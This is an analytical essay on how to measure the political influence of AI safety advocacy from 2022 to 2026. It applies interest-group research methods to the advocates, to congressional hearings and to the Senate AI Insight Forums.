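# Measuring the political influence of AI safety advocacy

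## What political influence means and who the AI safety advocates are

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to get governments to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Advocates worry that AI systems could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control, and some consider human extinction a serious possibility. Before 2022 they mostly did research and philanthropy that few politicians had heard of. Since then they have asked governments to license developers, require safety tests and published safety plans, set up public institutes to study frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) and, in some cases, halt development completely. Most of the effort has gone into Washington, London and a few American state capitals.

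Observers disagree about what AI safety advocacy has achieved. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described a movement at the centre of American policymaking. Fifteen months later, a new president revoked the executive order that many advocates regarded as their main federal achievement. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where giving does most good, and it supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. The attacks are weak evidence that the movement ever changed a policy, although governments do not usually attack groups they think harmless.

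### Influence as a difference

Influence here means the difference between what a government did and what it would have done had the advocates not acted. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so every method of measuring influence is a way of estimating it. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, defines influence similarly, as a causal relation between what an actor wants and the outcome.

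Suppose a legislature makes AI developers publish safety plans and submit to independent audits. If it would have required the plans anyway, the advocates' influence is the audits alone. Advocates can also have a large influence when they appear to have lost, because they may have prevented a worse loss. Their influence can also be negative. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* that movements sometimes provoke a backlash that leaves them worse off than if they had not acted. If an AI safety campaign frightened investors into funding a bigger campaign against regulation, the effects of that opposition would have to be subtracted from the safety campaign's gains.

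A group's activity is a poor measure of its influence. Dür notes that one group may lobby very little because officials, wanting to avoid a fight, have already given it what it wants, while another may lobby hard mainly to keep its own members happy. Access, meaning direct contact with decision-makers through meetings, testimony or invited forums, is a better measure because most persuasion requires it. But a senator can listen to a witness and still vote the other way. In *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, Dür and De Bièvre (2008) criticize many researchers of European lobbying for explaining who gets access without studying influence.

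Success is harder to separate out. The political theorist Brian Barry, whose argument Lukes and Haglund (2005) set out in *Power and Luck*, split it in two. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is the increase in that probability if you try. So:

probability of success when you try = luck + decisiveness

If a transparency law has a 60% chance of passing without a campaign and a 70% chance with one, the campaigners will succeed seven times in ten, but six of those seven successes would have happened without them. Barry's own example was that if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) examines the same gap between success and influence with a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities. The survey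 includes organisations that hardly lobby and asks how far they attained their goals anyway.

Barry treats power as a capacity, measured by how much opposition an actor can overcome. An actor can have power without using it, and his scheme has difficulty with such cases. Keith Dowding, who developed the scheme further, called business owners "systematically lucky" because governments look after them unasked. Lukes and Haglund reply that an advantage which recurs year after year is not luck. Business owners constrain politicians simply by doing business, since election results depend partly on the economy. The objection applies fairly easily to AI. A company whose data centres a government wants to attract may get the rules it likes without lobbying for them, and a record of lobbying contacts would then greatly understate its power.

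### The steps from money to lasting law

Successful advocacy usually proceeds in steps. Donors pay for staff, who gain access to officials. Officials put the issue on their agenda and begin to discuss it in the advocates' terms. Drafters write the advocates' ideas into bill text, a legislature or a president adopts the text, and an agency enforces it. The policy then has to survive the next change of government. Each common indicator, from a count of hearings to an institute's budget, measures one of these steps.

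Amenta and colleagues divide the middle of this chain into agenda setting, legislative content, passage and implementation, and report that protest has the most effect at the agenda stage. A movement can therefore score very well on measures of the early stages but have little effect on the law. The choice of step can even determine whether a study finds any effect. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* compares two studies of the American civil rights movement and equal employment law. Burstein counted the sponsors of bills and found that protest had no effect, while Santoro scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a large effect.

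Real cases also skip steps. Dür imagines a European directive that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had shaped it before the Commission proposed it. A researcher who counted only meetings with legislators would conclude that the groups had been idle. Halpin and Fraussen (2017) argue that judging influence requires close knowledge of the individual issue, and that counts across many issues are better at capturing engagement. That seems right, so researchers should treat a total of meetings or dollars as a starting point for studying influence, since it is seldom enough to show how much influence a group had.

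### Who belongs to the movement

Campaign groups such as PauseAI and Encode clearly count as AI safety advocates, since they openly ask governments for new rules. PauseAI wants development of the most advanced systems to stop, while Encode, which began as a youth organisation, backs state and federal bills. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, count when they join such efforts, but telling a reporter that they worry about AI is not in itself an organised effort.

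A narrow definition of AI safety advocates is limited roughly to organisations, and the academics who work with them, that publicly press governments to act against catastrophic AI risk. Amenta and colleagues define political movements in general even more strictly. Under their definition, a movement must mobilise ordinary citizens against a lack of political power, which rules out business and professional groups. PauseAI, with its local chapters, would qualify, but a foundation that pays for research fellowships would not.

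The wide definition adds funders, the think tanks and fellows they pay for, and the networks of effective altruists who move between these jobs. Politico used such a definition, with Open Philanthropy at its centre. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It had given $55 million to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a technology think tank, and another $42 million in 2021. In the spring of 2023 it gave RAND, a policy research organisation, more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. It had also set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

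These people are not necessarily all advocates. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. RAND said that its rules prevent any funder from shaping its conclusions. Politico's reporters found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy offered to consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though the document also included a commitment to ideological diversity. This is decent evidence of what the funder hoped for, but it does not show that every fellow is a lobbyist.

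AI companies are the hardest group to classify as safety advocates. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as their declared purpose, Moskovitz was an early investor, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network supports candidates in favour of AI regulation. Yet Anthropic also sells the technology that the advocates want to restrain. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that such ties disqualify the movement from leading the opposition to the industry. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes advocates as divided over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing their systems or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. Advocates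 who want developers to stop would include Anthropic among the companies that need regulating.

These choices determine which movement is being measured. In 2023 RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing for advanced AI, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Matheny joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic that September. A definition that includes both men describes a movement divided on licensing, so no outcome on licensing could count as its success or failure. The definition also changes the counterfactual. Estimating PauseAI's influence means imagining that some campaigners had not campaigned, but estimating the wider movement's influence means imagining Washington without several of its technology think tanks and the AI industry without Anthropic, which is close to imagining a different history of AI.

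Estimates of campaign spending also depend on who counts as a safety advocate, so they need to list whom they include. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) put safety spending at $48 million for the 2026 election cycle. That figure covers groups and individual donors, some of them researchers at AI companies. It includes Guardrails Alliance, an organisation backed by technology workers that had raised $11.7 million. Gage places Guardrails Alliance in a separate faction, the "AI Populists", who think the problem with AI is who controls it and want to make the industry's donations a political liability. If AI safety advocacy means advocacy against catastrophic risk, much of that money probably falls outside it.

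### Events from 2022 to 2026

- November 2022: FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, goes bankrupt. OpenAI releases ChatGPT later that month.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence warning about the "risk of extinction from AI", with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that makes developers of the largest models report safety tests to the government.
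- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit and announces a government AI Safety Institute; the United States announces its own.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within five days.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California safety bill that advocacy groups had sponsored.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office.
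- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower California law on frontier models.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, also on frontier models.
- June 2026: The White House issues a new executive order on AI.
- November 2026: Democrats win control of Congress in midterm elections in which, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, voters' anger over data centres played a part.

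### Why FTX and OpenAI raised the question of decline

Bankman-Fried had been effective altruism's most famous donor and a large political donor. When FTX failed, his foundation's grants stopped, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud. The movement lost money and reputation at once. Both help a movement gain political access, so it was reasonable to expect its influence to fall.

The expected fall in the advocates' influence is hard to find in the year after FTX's bankruptcy. The extinction statement, Biden's order and the British summit all came after it, and Politico published its account of a network spread across Washington eleven months after it. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook and survived the crash. ChatGPT had meanwhile made politicians curious about AI, which may have helped the advocates more than FTX hurt them. The scandal was still linked to effective altruism,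 though, and Politico introduced it as the movement made famous by the "disgraced FTX founder".

The OpenAI crisis also hurt AI safety advocates. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and two of the four directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for a few days, denied that a specific disagreement about safety had led to the decision. Many people still saw the removal as a coup over AI safety. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned while Toner and McCauley left the board.

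People sympathetic to the movement had legal authority over OpenAI, the leading AI company, but could not enforce a decision that employees and investors opposed. This reinforced the doubts of people who already questioned the movement's strength. The episode is good evidence about power inside OpenAI. It bears on government indirectly, through its effect on the standing of the people who advise officials, and is weak evidence about whether those officials changed a policy as a result.

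### Captured Washington, or outweighed by industry

People who think the movement captured Washington start with 2023, when Politico found Horizon fellows in the offices of the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Politico also reported that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the biggest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might legislate on AI only once, so attention to extinction would come at the expense of everything else.

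Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. The senators' offices that replied said that senators and their senior staff made the decisions. Both camps agreed that the fellows filled a shortage of technical staff. This suggests a more ordinary explanation for some of the access, which is that offices needed people who understood AI and someone else would pay the fellows' salaries.

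The opposing view is that industry outweighed the advocates from the start. The companies employ the experts and make the investments that governments want, so they have the kind of power Lukes and Haglund describe even before they spend anything on politics. They can also spend heavily. Leading the Future, a political committee opposed to AI regulation, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's president, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began donating because he feared such money would scare politicians into silence.

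That view assumes that money influences policy, and research is split on whether it does. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts two well-known American studies. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues over four years and found no consistent link between lobbying resources and success. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined some 2,000 policy questions and found that the positions of leading interest groups helped predict what government did. Hashim and Irwin write that by October 2026, Leading the Future had gone a quarter without a new donation and safety committees had become major funders.

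Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides look at different stages of policymaking and count different people as AI safety advocates. The argument that advocates captured policymaking rests on their access and their influence on the agenda in 2023, and it counts think tanks and fellows as part of the movement. The argument that industry has more influence rests mostly on which policies became law and which lasted, and it treats small campaign groups as the typical advocates. Both could be accurate, since a movement can have allies in a dozen Senate offices without getting a law passed.

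## How political scientists measure the influence of interest groups

Dür sorts the methods for measuring lobbying influence into three types. In process tracing, researchers follow one decision step by step and look for signs that a group shaped it. Attributed influence relies on the judgement of people close to events: the group itself, its rivals, officials or the press. Preference attainment measures how close a policy outcome is to what a group wanted, regardless of what caused the outcome. Dür thinks that process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, so the choice of method can affect whether a campaign appears to have succeeded.

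### Process tracing

In process tracing, a researcher collects evidence of a group's preferences, its attempts to persuade officials, the access it got, the officials' responses, the final decision and the group's reaction to it. Maria Green Cowles used this method to study the influence of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of company heads, on the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that committed the European Community to a single market. As evidence, she cited the Round Table's access to the main decision-makers, the ideas of its that reappeared in their decisions, and the timing of its campaign, which coincided with the revival of European integration. Such a study produces a judgement about one decision and an account of how the influence worked.

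The method underestimates influence because much lobbying happens in private, and a researcher can mistake a gap in the documents for a lack of influence. Interviews help, but lobbyists like to claim impact, officials like to deny being swayed, and both misremember. Careful researchers decide in advance what evidence each step should have left. The work is also slow, so researchers can cover only a few decisions, and they tend to pick the most controversial ones.

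Even with a complete record, researchers need a standard for how much influence counts as a lot. Dür describes a study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills. The fund was never created, and decisions moved to the international level, as the forum wanted. The study still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees, since the forum achieved its aims. The same dispute can arise over AI bills, where a clause defining which developers must report an accident looks technical but may matter more to advocates than anything else in the bill.

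### Attributed influence

Researchers usually measure attributed influence with a survey. They ask groups to rate their own influence or that of other groups, or they ask outside experts, and turn the answers into a score or a ranking. Surveys are cheap, and they can cover channels of influence that leave no documents, because respondents can consider everything they know about a group, including its private conversations and its election work.

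Respondents may have reasons to mislead, though. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents do not organise against it. In research on European trade policy by Dür and De Bièvre, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained that the other side had great influence and their own had little. Experts have less at stake, but they may generalise from one famous case or repeat what they have read. Dür's main objection is that all these people report perceptions of influence. The surveys also seldom cover what a group changed, which makes a high score hard to check.

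### Preference attainment

Preference attainment starts from positions. The researcher places each group's ideal policy and the final outcome on a scale and measures the distance between them. The simplest version stops there, but it ignores where policy stood at the beginning. The spatial version adds a reversion point, which is the policy that would apply if nobody took a decision:

success = |ideal − reversion point| − |ideal − outcome|

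The score is positive if the outcome is closer to the group's ideal than the reversion point was, and negative if it is further away.

Suppose a scale of AI regulation runs from 0, no duties on developers, to 100, a licence for every frontier model. Existing law stands at 10, and after a long fight the legislature passes a law at 40. Three invented groups care about the result:

| Group | Lobbying | Ideal | Distance from reversion point (10) | Distance from outcome (40) | Success |
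|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing campaign | Heavy | 100 | 90 | 60 | +30 |
| Insurers' association | None | 60 | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| Developers' association | Heavy | 0 | 10 | 40 | −30 |

The insurers score as well as the campaigners even though they never contacted anyone. The developers have the worst score but may have had the most influence. If the law would have ended up at 70 without their lobbying, they moved it 30 points, to 40. If it would have ended up at 35 without the licensing campaign, the campaign moved it only 5 points, and the rest of the campaign's score is due to other causes.

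Leaving out the reversion point changes the result in this example. Judged only by distance from the outcome, the developers (40) did better than the licensing campaign (60), although the law moved towards the campaign and away from the developers. Distance alone also penalises groups with extreme aims, such as those that want AI development to stop, because almost any realistic outcome is far from their ideal. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) compared several such measures using simulations and data on European lobbying. It found that assessments of success depended on whether the measure included a reversion point, but that different ways of including it gave largely similar results.

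A researcher still has to decide what the reversion point is. Suppose California law is already at 30 on the scale, federal law requires nothing, and Congress passes a national law at 20 that overrides the states. The licensing campaign scores +20 measured from the earlier federal law, but −10 measured from the California law that would have stayed in force. Both calculations are correct, so a researcher who reports only one can present the same law as a victory or a defeat.

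Groups also misstate what they want. A campaign may demand licences because it expects to bargain down to audits, which distorts any measure that treats its demands as its real goals. This distorts the spatial score less than it distorts plain distance. If the campaign's real ideal were 60, its score would still be +30, because the exaggeration adds 40 to both distances. The score is wrong only when the outcome goes beyond what the group really wanted.

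Preference attainment can be measured even when all the lobbying is secret, because it requires only positions and outcomes. For the same reason, it cannot show how a group got its way, or whether the group did anything at all. Dür adds that a simple success rate ignores how much each issue matters. A group that wins on 20% of issues may look weak even if those are the only ones it cares about. Opponents can also affect a group's success, as the developers did in the example. Egerod and Junk use statistical models to estimate how a group's success depends on its opponents' lobbying.

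### Estimating positions from documents

These methods require numerical estimates of groups' positions, which researchers often derive from the groups' own documents. *How To Measure Interest Group Influence*, a study of Italy's professional associations, describes the main techniques. In hand-coding, people divide a text into short units and assign each unit to a category. This is slow, and two coders may disagree. A program called Wordscores compares the words in a new document with those in reference documents whose positions the researcher already knows. Such reference documents are hard to find for interest groups.

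The political scientist Heike Klüver has instead used Wordfish, a program that needs no reference documents, on the comments that groups send to European Commission consultations. Wordfish estimates positions from how often each text uses each word:

expected count of word *j* in text *i* = exp(α*ᵢ* + ψ*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ*ω*ᵢ*)

Here α adjusts for the length of the text and ψ for how common the word is in general. β measures how strongly the word separates one side from the other, and ω is the position of the text's author. If some submissions on an AI bill often used "catastrophic" and others often used "innovation", both words would get large β values with opposite signs, and the model would place the authors at opposite ends of a line. Klüver runs the Commission's documents through the same model to see whether the Commission's position moved towards a group between the consultation paper and the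 final proposal.

The program treats word choice as a sign of policy position. Campaigners and corporate lawyers may use different words even when they want the same clause, and the program could count that difference in style as a disagreement. *How To Measure Interest Group Influence* warns that such methods are unreliable for short texts and poorly suited to legal language, and that they discard numbers. Discarding numbers is a serious problem for AI bills, many of which use a computing-power threshold to define which developers they cover. The program could score two drafts as identical even if their thresholds differed tenfold.

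### How far the measures disagree

The flaws of these methods would matter less if they all measured the same thing. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) tested whether they do in *Lobbying Influence*, a study of Swiss energy policy. They surveyed 680 organisations that had taken part in government consultations and got usable answers from 312. Each organisation rated its own influence on a six-point scale and listed others it considered influential. An organisation's reputation score was the number of times others named it. To measure preference attainment, the researchers took 44 questions from consultations on two bills and checked whether each organisation's answer matched what parliament finally adopted.

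Self-rated influence agreed modestly with reputation. Preference attainment did not track reputation, and it tracked self-rated influence only inconsistently. Parliament's decision matched the organisation's preference in 61% of cases, although more than half of the organisations were never named as influential.

The measures also produced opposite results for money. Organisations with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential, and others named them more often. But they were slightly less likely to get what they wanted, by about one percentage point for each step on a seven-step budget scale. This effect disappeared when the researchers counted political staff instead of money. They suggest that rich organisations may have shaped the first drafts, so any changes parliament made could only go against them. Another possibility is that these organisations spent their money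 on public campaigns that did not work.

The survey's results on access are relevant to most writing about AI lobbying. Appearing at parliamentary hearings and having a pass to the parliament building explained part of the link between a group's money and its reputation for influence. But none of the 13 activities in the survey, on its own, explained a significant part of the link between money and preference attainment, meaning how far policy matches what the group wants. This is one survey in a country with unusually open consultations, and it cannot establish causes. Still, it suggests that visible access is more likely to give a group a reputation for influence than to get it the policy it prefers.

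### The advantage of defending the status quo

Groups that want to keep current policy usually succeed. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues in Washington and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. A bill in the United States must pass through many stages, and its opponents only need to stop it at one. A bill with an 80% chance of passing each of five stages has about a one-in-three chance of becoming law (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

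*How To Measure Interest Group Influence* argues that defenders of the status quo are the only groups whose influence researchers can properly quantify. These groups want to keep the existing policy, so they cannot exaggerate their position, and the less policy changes, the greater their influence. This is a useful way to establish a group's position, but it credits the defenders with every bill that fails, including those that fail because sponsors lose interest or the legislature runs out of time.

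*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) found that business, which often opposes new regulation, was less successful overall than citizen groups. This seems at first to contradict the idea that defenders have an advantage, but business could protect its interests when few groups were in conflict or when the European Parliament had a limited role. According to LSE's *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups*, the researchers started with 70 proposals that the European Commission introduced between 2008 and 2010, then identified 1,043 advocates on 112 disputed issues.

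That choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. Baumgartner's team asked lobbyists what they were working on, so the sample could include ideas that never became a formal proposal. The European sample contained only ideas that the Commission had already adopted as its own. A company that had quietly stopped a proposal before then would not be counted as successful, and one that was content with the old rules would get a lower score whenever a new rule passed. Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen acknowledge the objection that their finding may miss business success at the agenda-setting stage in *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*. A study that scored only the AI bills that reached a final vote would have the same bias.

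Until 2025, opponents of frontier AI laws in the United States could win by blocking bills. New laws in California and New York have partly reversed the positions. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) lists several AI bills before Congress, including the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would override state laws. Safety advocates can now win by blocking that bill, but its failure would be weak evidence of their influence because most bills fail anyway.

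### Gamson's two tests for movements

The methods so far come from research on lobbying, which often treats groups as established participants. Social movements frequently start as outsiders, and the sociologist William Gamson devised two tests for them in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 groups that challenged American authorities between 1800 and 1945. A group passes the first test, acceptance, if its opponents come to treat it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it represents. It passes the second, new advantages, if those people gain benefits the group sought. Gamson called the outcome a full response if a group passed both tests, co-optation if it gained only acceptance, pre-emption if its people gained only new advantages, and collapse if it passed neither. Most of his groups passed both or neither.

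AI safety advocates fit the two mixed cases better. In 2023 senators and ministers listened to them, but Congress passed no law that bound frontier developers. That looks like co-optation, although Biden's executive order gave them some of what they wanted. By the autumn of 2026 the White House was attacking effective altruism by name, while two large states had passed laws on frontier models. The movement had lost acceptance at the federal level, but much of the country's AI industry faced rules of a kind the movement had asked for.

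Acceptance is fairly easy to observe. New advantages are harder, because Gamson counted a benefit whether or not the group had caused it. The test therefore has the same weakness as preference attainment. The test also suits a movement with a definite constituency, such as a union whose members get a raise. AI safety advocates claim to act for everyone, and the benefit they promise is that certain disasters will not happen. Researchers cannot count averted disasters, so they have to count policies instead and assume that the policies work.

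### Press verdicts on AI safety

No survey like the Swiss one exists for AI safety. Most claims about the movement's influence come from journalists, and two Politico articles by the same reporter reached nearly opposite conclusions within a year. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, summarised the first as finding that more than a dozen fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were "directly influencing AI policy". The second, in 2024, reported that a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta had gained the upper hand. Its backers included the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

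The 2023 article relied heavily on who paid whom and where the fellows worked, which is evidence of access. The later article instead described legislators who had changed their tone. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had said that frontier models "freaked" him out, now wanted someone to specify the threat before he would legislate. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI Task Force, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies.

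A change of mind after lobbying is stronger evidence of influence than a job in the right office, but it is still weak. Obernolte may have disliked licensing all along. Lieu had another year to watch the technology, and people often become less afraid of things they see every day. The two articles are compatible, since the advocates could have been well placed in 2023 and then lost influence once the industry organised against them.

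ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported a similar verdict in 2024. Lawmakers and lobbyists called the industry's campaign successful, citing the lack of progress on any bill to regulate AI. The evidence for this attributed influence is an unchanged status quo, which, given Baumgartner's figures, we would expect on most issues even if the industry had done little. Lobbyists also have an interest in telling clients that lobbying works.

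Several articles that agree may amount to only one piece of evidence. Dür's worry about experts who repeat the literature also applies to reporters who read each other. Lazzaro's column repeated Politico's findings without independently checking them. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* also inferred influence over policy from the placement of fellows.

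Rivals' accusations are even harder to use as evidence. Wei et al. (2024), who study how AI companies might capture their regulators, question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly when companies make accusations that seem to serve their own interests. An investor who says that doomsayers control Washington may hope to discredit a safety bill. Advocates have reason to describe the industry as overwhelmingly powerful when they ask donors for money. As in European trade policy, each side attributes the real power to the other.

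AI safety advocates can be modest about their own influence. ethanelasky, who works on AI safety in the San Francisco Bay Area, wrote in a November 2026 blog post that he and many people he talks to there treat Washington as outside their control. He considered this a mistake because the wording of the pending bills was still open. This is only one post, and he had a reason to stress how little his colleagues did, since he wanted to persuade them to engage with Congress. Still, his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that a disciplined network runs AI policy.

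Press verdicts also go out of date quickly. On September 10, 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. Four days later, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". Both could be right, because Gold was writing about introducing a bill and Basu about agreeing on a law. But a researcher who coded the headlines would record the advocates' influence rising and then collapsing within four days.

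Reports like these can establish facts that process tracing needs, such as who paid a salary, who attended a meeting and what a legislator said before and after. They can also establish a group's reputation for power, which has its own effects because officials return the calls of people they believe to be powerful and opponents raise money against them. They cannot establish what Congress would have done without the advocates. Interviews would come closer if reporters asked who proposed a particular clause, who objected to it and what the drafters would have written otherwise. Officials usually deny that outsiders influence them, so a senator who admits that a group changed the bill is more believable than a lobbyist who takes credit for it.

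Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren have turned this kind of cross-checking into a procedure, which Dür recommends as one way to combine methods. The researcher asks a group what it achieved, asks the other main participants whether they agree, then checks both answers against a reconstruction of how the decision was made. For an AI law, that would mean interviewing its sponsors, the advocates and the companies separately about the same provisions and comparing their answers with successive drafts. Dür warns that the answers may conflict and that there is no rule for reconciling them.

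## Meetings, hearings and Senate forums

Access to politicians is better documented than most of the steps between a donation and a law. Congress publishes witness lists, British ministers disclose many of their meetings, and campaign groups often announce how many politicians they have briefed. These contacts are fairly easy to count, but it is harder to tell why a politician agreed to one, and the count means little without a total to compare it with.

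### How committees choose witnesses

A congressional committee's members and staff suggest witnesses for a hearing, and the chair decides which to invite. Since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. An invitation may mean that the chair wants to learn about a subject or wants public support for a position already held, or that somebody wants the other side represented.

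Only some of these motives leave room for influence. If a senator invites an AI safety researcher to learn from them, the testimony might change the senator's mind. If the senator already favours regulation and wants an expert to say so on camera, the invitation is a result of their existing agreement. A witness who is there for balance may have been invited by a chair who disagrees with them.

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, provides a baseline for judging who gets invited to testify. It covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings from 1960 to 2018, sorted by employer. Federal officials made up 25%, and businesses and their trade associations about 17%. Most AI safety advocates would fall under think tanks and universities, which supplied 8.5% of witnesses, or nonprofits, which supplied 7.5%. Together these two groups supplied about one witness in six, so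 it is ordinary for a professor or the head of a nonprofit to testify.

The stage of policymaking affects who is invited to testify. In the House, hearings on a specific bill had more witnesses, and more kinds of witness, than other hearings. A larger share of their witnesses came from labour unions, trade associations and membership groups, and a smaller share were officials, researchers and corporations. Ban and colleagues think committees look for analysis before the chair has committed to a bill, and afterwards want to know which groups will support or oppose it.

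Most of the AI hearings and forums described below were not about a specific bill, so researchers and companies had a relatively good chance of being invited. A safety researcher's appearance at such an event mainly suggests that the committee was still exploring the subject. An invitation for PauseAI to testify on a particular bill would be better evidence that legislators saw the movement as a constituency whose support they needed.

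Party control also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share from think tanks and universities rose by about two points, from an average of 9.3%. Republicans took the House in 2023 while Biden was president, so researchers' chances of testifying there may have improved slightly for reasons unrelated to AI.

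Congress's own expertise also affects the witness list. In 1995, Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on science. The share of researchers among witnesses then fell by at least 24% at the two House committees that had used the office most. Ban and colleagues suggest that these committees had lost staff who knew which scientists to invite. If so, the technology fellows Open Philanthropy helped place in Congress could have affected access indirectly by helping offices find experts. Nobody has shown that they did, but researchers could check by asking committee staff who proposed each witness.

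### The nine Insight Forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that ordinary committee hearings were not enough to deal with AI. He promised a series of "AI Insight Forums", which he hosted with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, lists the forums' guests to help readers see who was influencing lawmakers.

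The first forum, on September 13, had 22 guests, including Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. About 60% of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies. More than 65 senators came, but they could not ask questions, and the hosts excluded the press. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent".

Eight more forums took place by December 6, on innovation; the workforce; "high impact" uses of AI such as lending and health care; elections; privacy and liability; transparency and copyright; "doomsday scenarios"; and national security. Later guest lists were more varied. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities.

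The guest lists for all nine forums add up to 165 places. They include at least four speakers who attended more than once, not two as Miller wrote: Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation; and Alex Karp and Eric Fanning, who also appear in a partial list for the first forum in CDIA's *Topics and Issues*. So at most 161 different people took part.

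### Coding the "doomsday" forum

Seventeen people attended the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks. Three of them were AI safety advocates under the narrow definition, which covers campaign organisations and the academics who work with them. Malo Bourgon ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superhuman AI for two decades. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, were leading signatories of the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

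The wide definition adds two guests. Jared Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, and Huey-Meei Chang worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which started with money from Open Philanthropy. Chang is a doubtful case because she specialized in Chinese science and technology. A generous coder might also include Aleksander Mądry, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for catastrophic risks, and Rocco Casagrande, who chaired a biosecurity consultancy. That would bring the total to seven, or 41%.

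The other guests included union and civil society representatives who wanted regulation but worried mainly about other harms, such as discrimination. Executives and investors also came, including Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, two prominent critics of warnings about extinction.

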